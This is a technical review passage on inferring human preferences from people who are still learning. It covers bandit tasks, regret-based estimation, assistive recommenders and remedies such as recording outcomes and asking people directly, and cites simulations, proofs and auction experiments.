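In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020), the value learner had the chooser's true noise parameter, so its only mistake was to assume that the chooser had nothing left to learn. The simulated chooser learned by trial and error to move around a grid of 25 squares. The value learner initially gave each of 25 possible sets of rewards a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, its probability for the true set was only slightly higher. The earliest attempts misled it most. Later attempts were more informative because the chooser's behaviour was closer to what the value learner expected, but they didn't outweigh the early ones.

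A person who doesn't know that an option exists can also mislead a value learner. For example, the learner may think a diner rejected an excellent restaurant every night when the diner had never heard of it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted chooser who can see a nearby reward but not a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. In the paper's simulations, assuming Boltzmann rationality for everyone harmed inference far more than the differences between irrational choosers did. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that a wrong assumption about the available options can, in the extreme case, push the learner towards the opposite of the person's true values.

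### Recommendations that stop people exploring

A system that acts on its mistake can also change what the person learns. In the first restaurant example, for the diner with six dinners left, trying the new restaurant at once was worth 20 points more on average than never trying it. If a booking system treats the request for the new restaurant as a slip and books the known one, the diner loses those 20 points. The record then shows six dinners at the known restaurant, which seems to confirm that the diner prefers it.

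Chan and colleagues prove that a system can become stuck in this way permanently. Their example has one option of known value and one of unknown value. The person always requests whichever looks better so far, and the system always plays the option the person has requested most often. If bad luck makes the unknown option look worse at first, both the person and the system may settle on the known one. The person then learns nothing more about the unknown option, so the requests never change. This person would have become stuck without help too, so the proof shows only that the system doesn't prevent it. Without the system, an epsilon-greedy chooser would eventually discover the better option through random choices. A system that overrides those choices prevents this discovery, which may be why the epsilon-greedy chooser lost the most points in the simulations.

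Recommendation services usually can't override a user's choice, but they decide what to offer. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated a user who rejects an item only when another is clearly better. A new user therefore accepts almost everything, and accepting an item means only that it might still be the best. The system sees whether the user accepts each item but not how much they enjoy it.

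The researchers compared several ways of finding the user's best item in 1,000 simulated problems, with a target of 99% success. One method recommended all the items equally often and picked the one with the most acceptances. Another, called track-and-stop, is close to optimal when feedback on each item doesn't change over time:

| Number of items | Success when picking the most accepted | Success with track-and-stop |
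|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 70% | 96% |
| 20 | 48% | 95% |
| 100 | 13% | 93% |

Counting acceptances works badly because exploring users accept several good items almost every time, so the counts for those items barely differ. Track-and-stop did much better but missed its target with five or more items. Yao and colleagues explain that early responses can lead it to use most of its remaining recommendations on the wrong items. An algorithm that first gave users time to gain experience succeeded in every problem with a 99% target.

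*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how such errors build up. If a service shows someone mostly thrillers, they learn to judge thrillers but not comedies. They may then turn down a comedy they would have loved, and the service takes the refusal as evidence that they dislike comedies. The paper argues that these mistakes "cannot be simply modeled as random noise" because they depend on what the person has already tried. They all point in the same direction, so they don't cancel out over many choices as random mistakes tend to.

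Users who trust a service completely cause a related problem. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) finds that a simple recommender stops learning when its predictions are good enough for people to follow blindly, because their choices then only repeat what it already predicted.

### When fixed noise is good enough

All these examples involve people who have a lot to learn, but in many everyday choices people have little to learn. According to the formula for the inferred difference, assuming fixed softmax noise gives the right answer only when the person's noise scale is close to the one the learner assumes and either the information bonus is close to zero or the options are equally informative.

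Familiar options meet the first condition. Someone who has eaten at two restaurants 50 times each will learn almost nothing from one more visit. Short horizons help meet both conditions, because people with few choices left have little reason to explore. Even with many choices left, there may be little to learn if one option is clearly better and its quality doesn't change. A wrong noise scale also does no harm when the goal is only to rank two equally familiar options, because it changes the size of the inferred difference but not its sign.

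Leaving exploration out of a value learner's model of people can have little effect, even in bandit tasks. In the experiment by Paunov and colleagues, people's tendency to repeat their last choice predicted what they chose far better than relative uncertainty did. A value learner in that setting would have been more likely to misread people by ignoring habit than by ignoring exploration.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine how accurate a model of human choice has to be. They prove that a very small modelling error can cause a very large error in the inferred rewards, but the proof requires an unlikely kind of person, whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. They also prove that the average squared error in the inferred rewards can't exceed a fixed multiple of the gap between the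 real and assumed choice probabilities, provided that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downward by at least some minimum amount as the reward values change. Roughly, this condition means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person who already prefers it switch to another. In their tests with simulated choosers and human data, small modelling errors didn't lead to large errors in the inferred rewards.

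This guarantee is useful when people explore only a little. In the example with the 60-point favourite, suppose the true difference can't exceed 16 points in either direction. With an information bonus of 1 point, the guarantee limits the typical error to about 1.5 points. With a bonus of 12 points, the limit is 35 points, which is too loose to rule out a reversed preference. Collecting more choices doesn't tighten the limit.

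One practical solution is to let people practise before their choices are recorded, which makes those choices more consistent as well as better informed. Giles and Chan's simulations support this, since the learner's errors were largest at the start, and they note that researchers who collect demonstrations often do it already.

People also tend to prefer to learn from consistent choosers. In *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* (Morishita, Murawski and colleagues, 2025), 55 participants watched two simulated partners choose among three options that paid off 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. One partner had little decision noise and the other had a lot. If both knew the true chances, the consistent partner would pick the best option 99% of the time and the noisy one 46% of the time. Participants then chose one partner to watch for another 60 turns. They saw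 the partner's choices and payoffs but not the results of their own choices.

The researchers expected people to prefer the noisy partner, who would reveal more about the less familiar options at no cost to the observer. Most participants chose the consistent partner (p < 0.001). In a further analysis of 74 people, including some from a pilot study, the partner's success best predicted this choice. Predictability mattered less, and the amount of information the partner gathered had no reliable effect. People who preferred consistent partners also relied more on copying them. The noisy partner's randomness was constant and lowered its earnings, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge someone who explores early and then settles down.

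A consistent demonstrator is easy to copy but reveals little about the options they rarely choose. At 99% consistency, the partner would choose one of the two worse options less than once in 60 turns, on average. An observer who saw only those choices would know which option was best but have almost no evidence about how the other two compared.

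## Can preferences be recovered from a person who is still learning?

Someone who is still learning tries the worse options too and gives them up at different times, so a value learner might find out more about those options from this person than from a consistent demonstrator. In what computer scientists call the inverse bandit problem, the demonstrator plays a bandit task and sees the payoff of each choice, while the value learner sees only the choices, in order, and has to infer the options' average payoffs. This is harder than inferring the values of a settled chooser, because the demonstrator's way of choosing changes with payoffs that the value learner never sees.

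Regret measures how many points the demonstrator loses by not choosing the best option every time:

regret after T choices = T × (best average payoff) − (sum of the average payoffs of the chosen options)

A diner who goes to a 55-point restaurant ten times when a 60-point one is available has a regret of 50 points. A no-regret demonstrator's average regret per choice falls towards zero. For example, the diner's total regret might be 50 points after 100 dinners and 80 after 1,000, so the average falls from 0.5 points per dinner to 0.08.

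### From mistaken beliefs to learning

In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could determine what an agent values "by observation during, rather than after, learning", according to *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022). Most later methods assumed that the agent had finished learning.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. If someone walks towards a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café, the program allows for the possibility that they wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. In another example, a person went to a doughnut shop twice and took a long detour to the café once, apparently to avoid passing the doughnuts. The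 program assigned a 59% probability to this person preferring the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The person was invented, and could be wrong about which shops were open but not about how much they would enjoy the food.

Chan and colleagues studied people who are learning what they enjoy. In their assistive bandit, the person requests an option, a system decides which one to play, and the person sees the payoff. They found that a poor strategy can be easy to assist. If every payoff is 1 or 0, a person who follows win-stay-lose-shift requests the same option again after a 1 and a different one after a 0. The system can therefore work out every payoff and play as well as someone who sees them. In simulations with 50 choices, the person and system together had a regret of 3.5 points, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help.

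A demonstrator who is still learning a task can reveal more about their preferences than one who already knows it. Giles and Chan give an example that works roughly like two buttons, each of which delivers an apple or a banana with equal chance. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. Someone who doesn't know it will tend to press the same button again after getting the fruit they like and switch after getting the other, so a value learner that sees the fruit can infer the preference. In their grid simulations, the learning demonstrator was more informative when choices were noisy, and the experienced one when choices were precise.

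### What the number of tries reveals

An efficient explorer keeps trying an inferior option until its payoffs show clearly that it is inferior. This takes more tries when the gap between its average payoff and the best option's is small. If the gap is Δ, the number of tries over T choices is roughly

n = C × ln T / Δ²

where C is a constant. The gap enters as a square because the typical error in an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so a gap half as large takes four times as many tries to detect. If a diner tries one inferior restaurant 20 times and another 80 times, the second has about half the gap. A settled expert would go to neither and so reveal only that both are inferior.

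Counting tries alone isn't reliable, because C can differ between options even when the demonstrator explores efficiently. If C is twice as large for the restaurant with 80 visits, its gap is 71% of the other restaurant's instead of half, and a longer record doesn't correct this error.

Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the value learner knows the demonstrator's strategy. Suppose the demonstrator uses UCB, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a bonus of √(2 ln T / n) for an option tried n times so far. When the demonstrator tries an inferior option for the last time, its estimated payoff plus bonus must exceed the best option's. Soon afterwards the demonstrator returns to the best option, whose total must now be higher. The two totals were therefore almost equal, which means that

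gap ≈ bonus of the inferior option − bonus of the best option

The value learner can calculate both bonuses just by counting choices. Suppose that in a task with 1,000 choices, the demonstrator has tried the inferior option 50 times and the best one 800 times at that point. The bonuses are then 0.53 and 0.13, so the gap is about 0.39. If the value learner knows the form of the bonus but not its size, it can still find the relative sizes of the gaps, for example that one option is twice as far behind the best as another.

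Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on accuracy that applies to any method and any demonstrator. If the demonstrator tries an option n times on average, there are always payoffs for which the average error in that option's estimated value is at least 1/(16√n). Their estimators come within a constant and a logarithmic factor of this limit.

The limit falls very slowly for an efficient explorer, who tries the inferior option a number of times proportional to the logarithm of T, the total number of choices. Halving the limit requires four times as many of these tries, which means going from 1,000 choices to a trillion. A demonstrator who explores more than necessary earns less but is much easier to learn from.

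### When the strategy is unknown

A value learner who doesn't know the demonstrator's strategy may learn nothing about the size of the gaps between payoffs. Guo and colleagues describe a demonstrator who chooses at random for a fixed period and then settles on whichever option looked best. If the random period grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the total number of choices, it might last 100 choices out of 1,000 and 10,000 out of a million, so regret per choice approaches zero as T grows. But the demonstrator tries all the inferior options about equally often, whatever their payoffs.

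Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee accurate values when the value learner knows only that the demonstrator has vanishing regret. Their proof uses the diner who goes to the same restaurant every night. If that restaurant is worth 60 points and the other is worth either 59 or 20, the diner makes the same choices and has zero regret in both cases. Any estimate of the other restaurant's value is therefore wrong by at least 19.5 points in one of the two cases.

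The diner in this proof is lucky to have found the best restaurant without exploring, but the difficulty doesn't depend on that luck. It also arises with the demonstrator who explores at random and then settles, a strategy that achieves vanishing regret whatever the payoffs are.

The best option is easier to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a value learner can predict that the demonstrator's most recent choice is the best one. These predictions repeat the demonstrator's choices one step later, so they lose the same points, except for the arbitrary first prediction. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the demonstrator's regret is at most f(T), the predictions lose at most 1 + f(T) points in total. A value learner that must give one answer at the end can use the demonstrator's most frequent choice, but the guarantee is weaker by a factor equal to the number of options.

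This guarantee is very weak early on, when the demonstrator is still making mistakes. A system that copies a diner's last choice will also copy every disappointing experiment. It becomes a good guide to the diner's preferences only after the diner has mostly worked them out.

### When the noise never disappears

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result about pooled choices concerns a different demonstrator, who applies a softmax rule with a constant τ to estimates whose total error grows more slowly than the number of choices. This demonstrator never achieves vanishing regret. If two restaurants are worth 60 and 55 points and τ is 5, they lose about 1.3 points per dinner on average, even after they know both values.

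These persistent mistakes reveal how far apart the options are. Let p(a) be the share of choices that went to option a. The value learner's estimate is

value of a = average value + τ × [ln p(a) − average of ln p over all options]

Suppose a diner with τ at 5 goes to three restaurants 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The restaurants' estimated values are then 4.1 points above average, 0.7 above and 4.8 below. Adding 20 points to every restaurant would not change the choices, so the value learner has to fix the average by convention. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore prove their result for normalised values, which add up to a fixed total.

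The missing average has to come from knowledge other than the choices themselves. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards can be determined exactly if the value learner knows some way of choosing whose expected reward is zero in every situation. For example, staying at home could serve as this reference point if it were always worth zero to the diner.

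The frequency method finds the normalised values in the long run, but its guaranteed error bound is loose. For the three restaurants, the part of the bound that covers limited data is 5.3 points after 10,000 dinners, at 95% confidence. This is more than the 3.5-point difference between the best two, whereas ordinary sampling error would be only about 0.1 points. This part of the bound is also inversely proportional to how often the diner chooses the least popular option, so it would be ten times as large if the diner went to the third restaurant 1% of the time instead of 10%.

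Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantees and conjectures fit together as follows:

| What the value learner wants to know | Demonstrator with vanishing regret | Demonstrator approaching a fixed softmax rule |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Possible by copying the last choice | Conjectured |
| How often a softmax chooser who knew the true values would pick each option | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
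| Normalised values | Impossible in general | Possible from choice frequencies |

The frequency method eventually finds the options' values, and accurate values give accurate choice probabilities and identify the best option. The conjectures are about how fast a value learner can succeed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can keep the total error in the choice probabilities below a constant times √(KT)/τ, where K is the number of options. Unlike the present guarantee, this bound wouldn't depend on how rarely the demonstrator picks the least popular option. They make a similar conjecture for problems in which a choice also changes the situation the demonstrator faces next.

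### Recovering what the demonstrator believes

The demonstrator may not know the options' true values yet, and their current choices depend only on what they believe. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) therefore try to recover the differences in value that the demonstrator believes exist between the options at each moment. They consider demonstrators who use Thompson sampling or a similar strategy.

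With two options, a value learner can turn the Thompson sampling formula around:

believed gap = total uncertainty × Φ⁻¹(probability of choosing the better-looking option)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The value learner can calculate total uncertainty without seeing any payoffs, because the Kalman filter's uncertainty depends only on how often the demonstrator has tried each option. It also needs the noise in the payoffs and the demonstrator's initial uncertainty. In the earlier example, the demonstrator chose the option that was 2 points ahead 59% of the time when total uncertainty was 8.49 and 76% of the time when it was 2.83. The formula gives a gap of about 2 points both times. A value learner that assumed fixed noise would infer that the preference had grown.

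The method breaks down as the demonstrator settles on one option. With total uncertainty at 2.83, choosing an option 99% of the time implies a gap of 6.6 points between the options, and choosing it 99.9% of the time implies 8.7, but it would take very many choices to tell these probabilities apart. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the moments when the demonstrator still has a reasonable chance of choosing either option.

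A single choice also doesn't reveal how likely the person was to make it. In one set of simulations, Petriconi and colleagues solved this by having demonstrators make 500 to 2,000 choices before updating their beliefs. No person would do this in daily life. An experimenter could get a similar effect by repeating the same instructed plays many times, as Wang and Wilson did with pairs of games, but a shop or streaming service usually can't.

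### How well people fit the assumptions

People don't follow any of these strategies exactly. In bandit experiments they seek information, vary their choices and repeat earlier ones, in proportions that differ from person to person. A value learner may therefore have to rely on a model of how a person learns that is only roughly right.

The effect of misjudging how a person learns differed between simulations. In Giles and Chan's grid task, a value learner still did well over a wide range of errors in one setting of the demonstrator's learning rule. It gave the true rewards a probability of at least 20%, far more than the value learner that ignored the demonstrator's learning. In the assistive bandit, the simulated chooser with an uncertainty bonus and softmax noise gained when the system assumed Thompson sampling, but lost 1.19 points when it assumed win-stay-lose-shift. The epsilon-greedy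 chooser gained only when the system assumed the correct strategy.

Habits are a more serious problem because they affect choices strongly and can bias the methods in opposite directions. Suppose someone tries an inferior option 20 times to learn about it and repeats each try three more times out of habit. A value learner that relies on the number of tries will count 80 and estimate the difference in value between that option and the better one at half its true size.

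The frequency method overestimates the gap between options when people tend to repeat their last choice. Suppose one option is worth 5 points more than another, the noise parameter τ is 5, and repeating the last choice is worth another 5 points. In the long run, a person chooses the better option about 81% of the time, compared with 73% without the habit, so the method estimates the gap as 7.2 points. People who avoid unfamiliar options cause a different error, because an option they rarely try for lack of information looks the same as one they have found to be bad.

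People choose inconsistently even when they have nothing left to learn, so the evidence on noise fits the softmax demonstrator better than one with vanishing regret. But their noise also depends on the horizon, so a frequency method that assumes a single τ will mix choices made with different amounts of noise. The formulas with ln T describe very long records, while many bandit experiments give people only 10 or 20 choices per game.

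### Tests with human data

Chan and colleagues, Giles and Chan, and Petriconi and colleagues used only simulated demonstrators. Guo and colleagues also simulated battery-charging experiments, based partly on real measurements. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave mathematical proofs. None of these studies tested whether its method could recover a person's values from their choices in a bandit task.

Psychologists routinely fit learning models to people's bandit choices, but they know the payoffs. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) notes that the inverse problem has received much less attention than the design of good bandit strategies. The only earlier paper it names on the problem is *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021), which applied its method to real decisions about liver transplants.

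Hüyük and colleagues model each decision as a choice based on features of the patient and the organ. The decision maker draws one possible set of weights for these features from their beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and then makes a softmax choice. The method uses only the features and decisions to estimate how the weights changed over the years. Its accuracy could be checked only on simulated data, because nobody recorded what the real decision makers believed. A change in the estimated weights might reflect new staff or new rules instead of learning.

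Online advertising provides a test in which researchers knew the true values. Advertisers bid repeatedly for positions on a search page. The search company sees their bids but not what a click is worth to them. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) shows how to infer these values by assuming only that advertisers learn with vanishing regret. The method picks the value that would make the advertiser's regret smallest.

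This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the search company knows the clicks and payments that each bid would have produced, and only the value of a click is unknown. Prices provide a scale for measuring that value, which choices in an inverse bandit lack. For example, if an advertiser pays 2.7 coins more to raise the chance of a click from 29% to 38%, the choice makes sense only if a click is worth at least 30 coins.

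Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on 120 people in groups of five. Each person received a value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins and took part in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. Regret fell with experience, as the method requires. The estimates were at least as accurate as those from methods that assume bidders have already settled on their best responses to each other.

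However, regret remained high for some people. Over the second half of the session, players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while players with the lowest value lost more than 50%. The low-value players kept bidding too much, perhaps out of frustration at losing, and the estimates of their values had large errors. The experimenters assigned the values at random, so personality can't explain this difference. A value learner that assumes everyone learns equally well could therefore be wrong mainly about people in a weak position.

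Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, estimated advertisers' values and learning rules together from real auctions on Microsoft's BingAds. Their method predicted bids about as well as standard machine learning when conditions stayed the same, and clearly better when conditions changed. This supports modelling people as learners, though the true values were unknown, so the researchers could test only the predictions.

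### Practical remedies

The most useful addition is often a record of outcomes, as in Giles and Chan's fruit example. If a music service records that a listener skipped a new song after ten seconds, it has evidence about what the listener learned from the song. The value learner still has to infer whether the listener liked it, because the record shows the outcome but not the reward.

A value learner should also model what the person knows and how many choices remain. Given the restaurants a diner has tried and the date the diner leaves town, it can estimate an information bonus instead of treating every experiment as a sign of liking. It should give the most weight to choices between equally familiar options and choices on the last evening.

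If the value learner doesn't know these things, it can give more weight to later choices. For the restaurant worth 8 points less than the favourite, suppose exploration affects the first 20 of 40 dinners. The estimate from all 40 choices is wrong by 6.3 points on average and has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Using only the last 20 removes the systematic error but raises the standard error to about 4 points, so the estimate is more accurate overall here. But if the person has settled completely on one restaurant, later choices provide less information about the gaps in value between restaurants.

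It can also be hard to tell when someone has finished learning. Nisan and Noti dropped the first half of each session because regret had levelled off by then, but they could calculate regret only because they had assigned the players' values. The players' behaviour didn't look settled, since they changed their bids more often as the session went on.

Another approach is to change what the options are worth. In the example where values can't be recovered, the value learner could offer the diner a voucher worth 10 points for the other restaurant. If that restaurant is worth 59 points, a diner who knows this will switch, and if it is worth 20, the diner will stay. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) proves that a system that can make such payments can learn the relative values of any no-regret learners. Learning them ten times as precisely takes about 100 times as many rounds.

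A system that chooses on someone's behalf can also help them learn. Chan and colleagues prove that the person and system together achieve vanishing regret if the system usually follows the person's most frequent request but keeps trying every option now and then, at a declining rate. The proof requires only that the person request the option with the best average so far more often than any other option. In simulations where the system could either choose or let the person choose, it learned to try options for the person first, then observe their choices, and finally choose for them.

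Finally, the value learner can ask the person. When Evans and colleagues showed people someone walking past one doughnut shop to reach another, some thought the walker preferred the second shop and others thought the walker didn't know the first was open. The walker could say which was true. People can also report their beliefs to some extent, as they did in Paunov and colleagues' task. Asking people how much they value something they haven't tried is less useful, because they can only guess. It is better to ask what they have already tried, what they expect from the alternatives and whether they will have another chance to choose.
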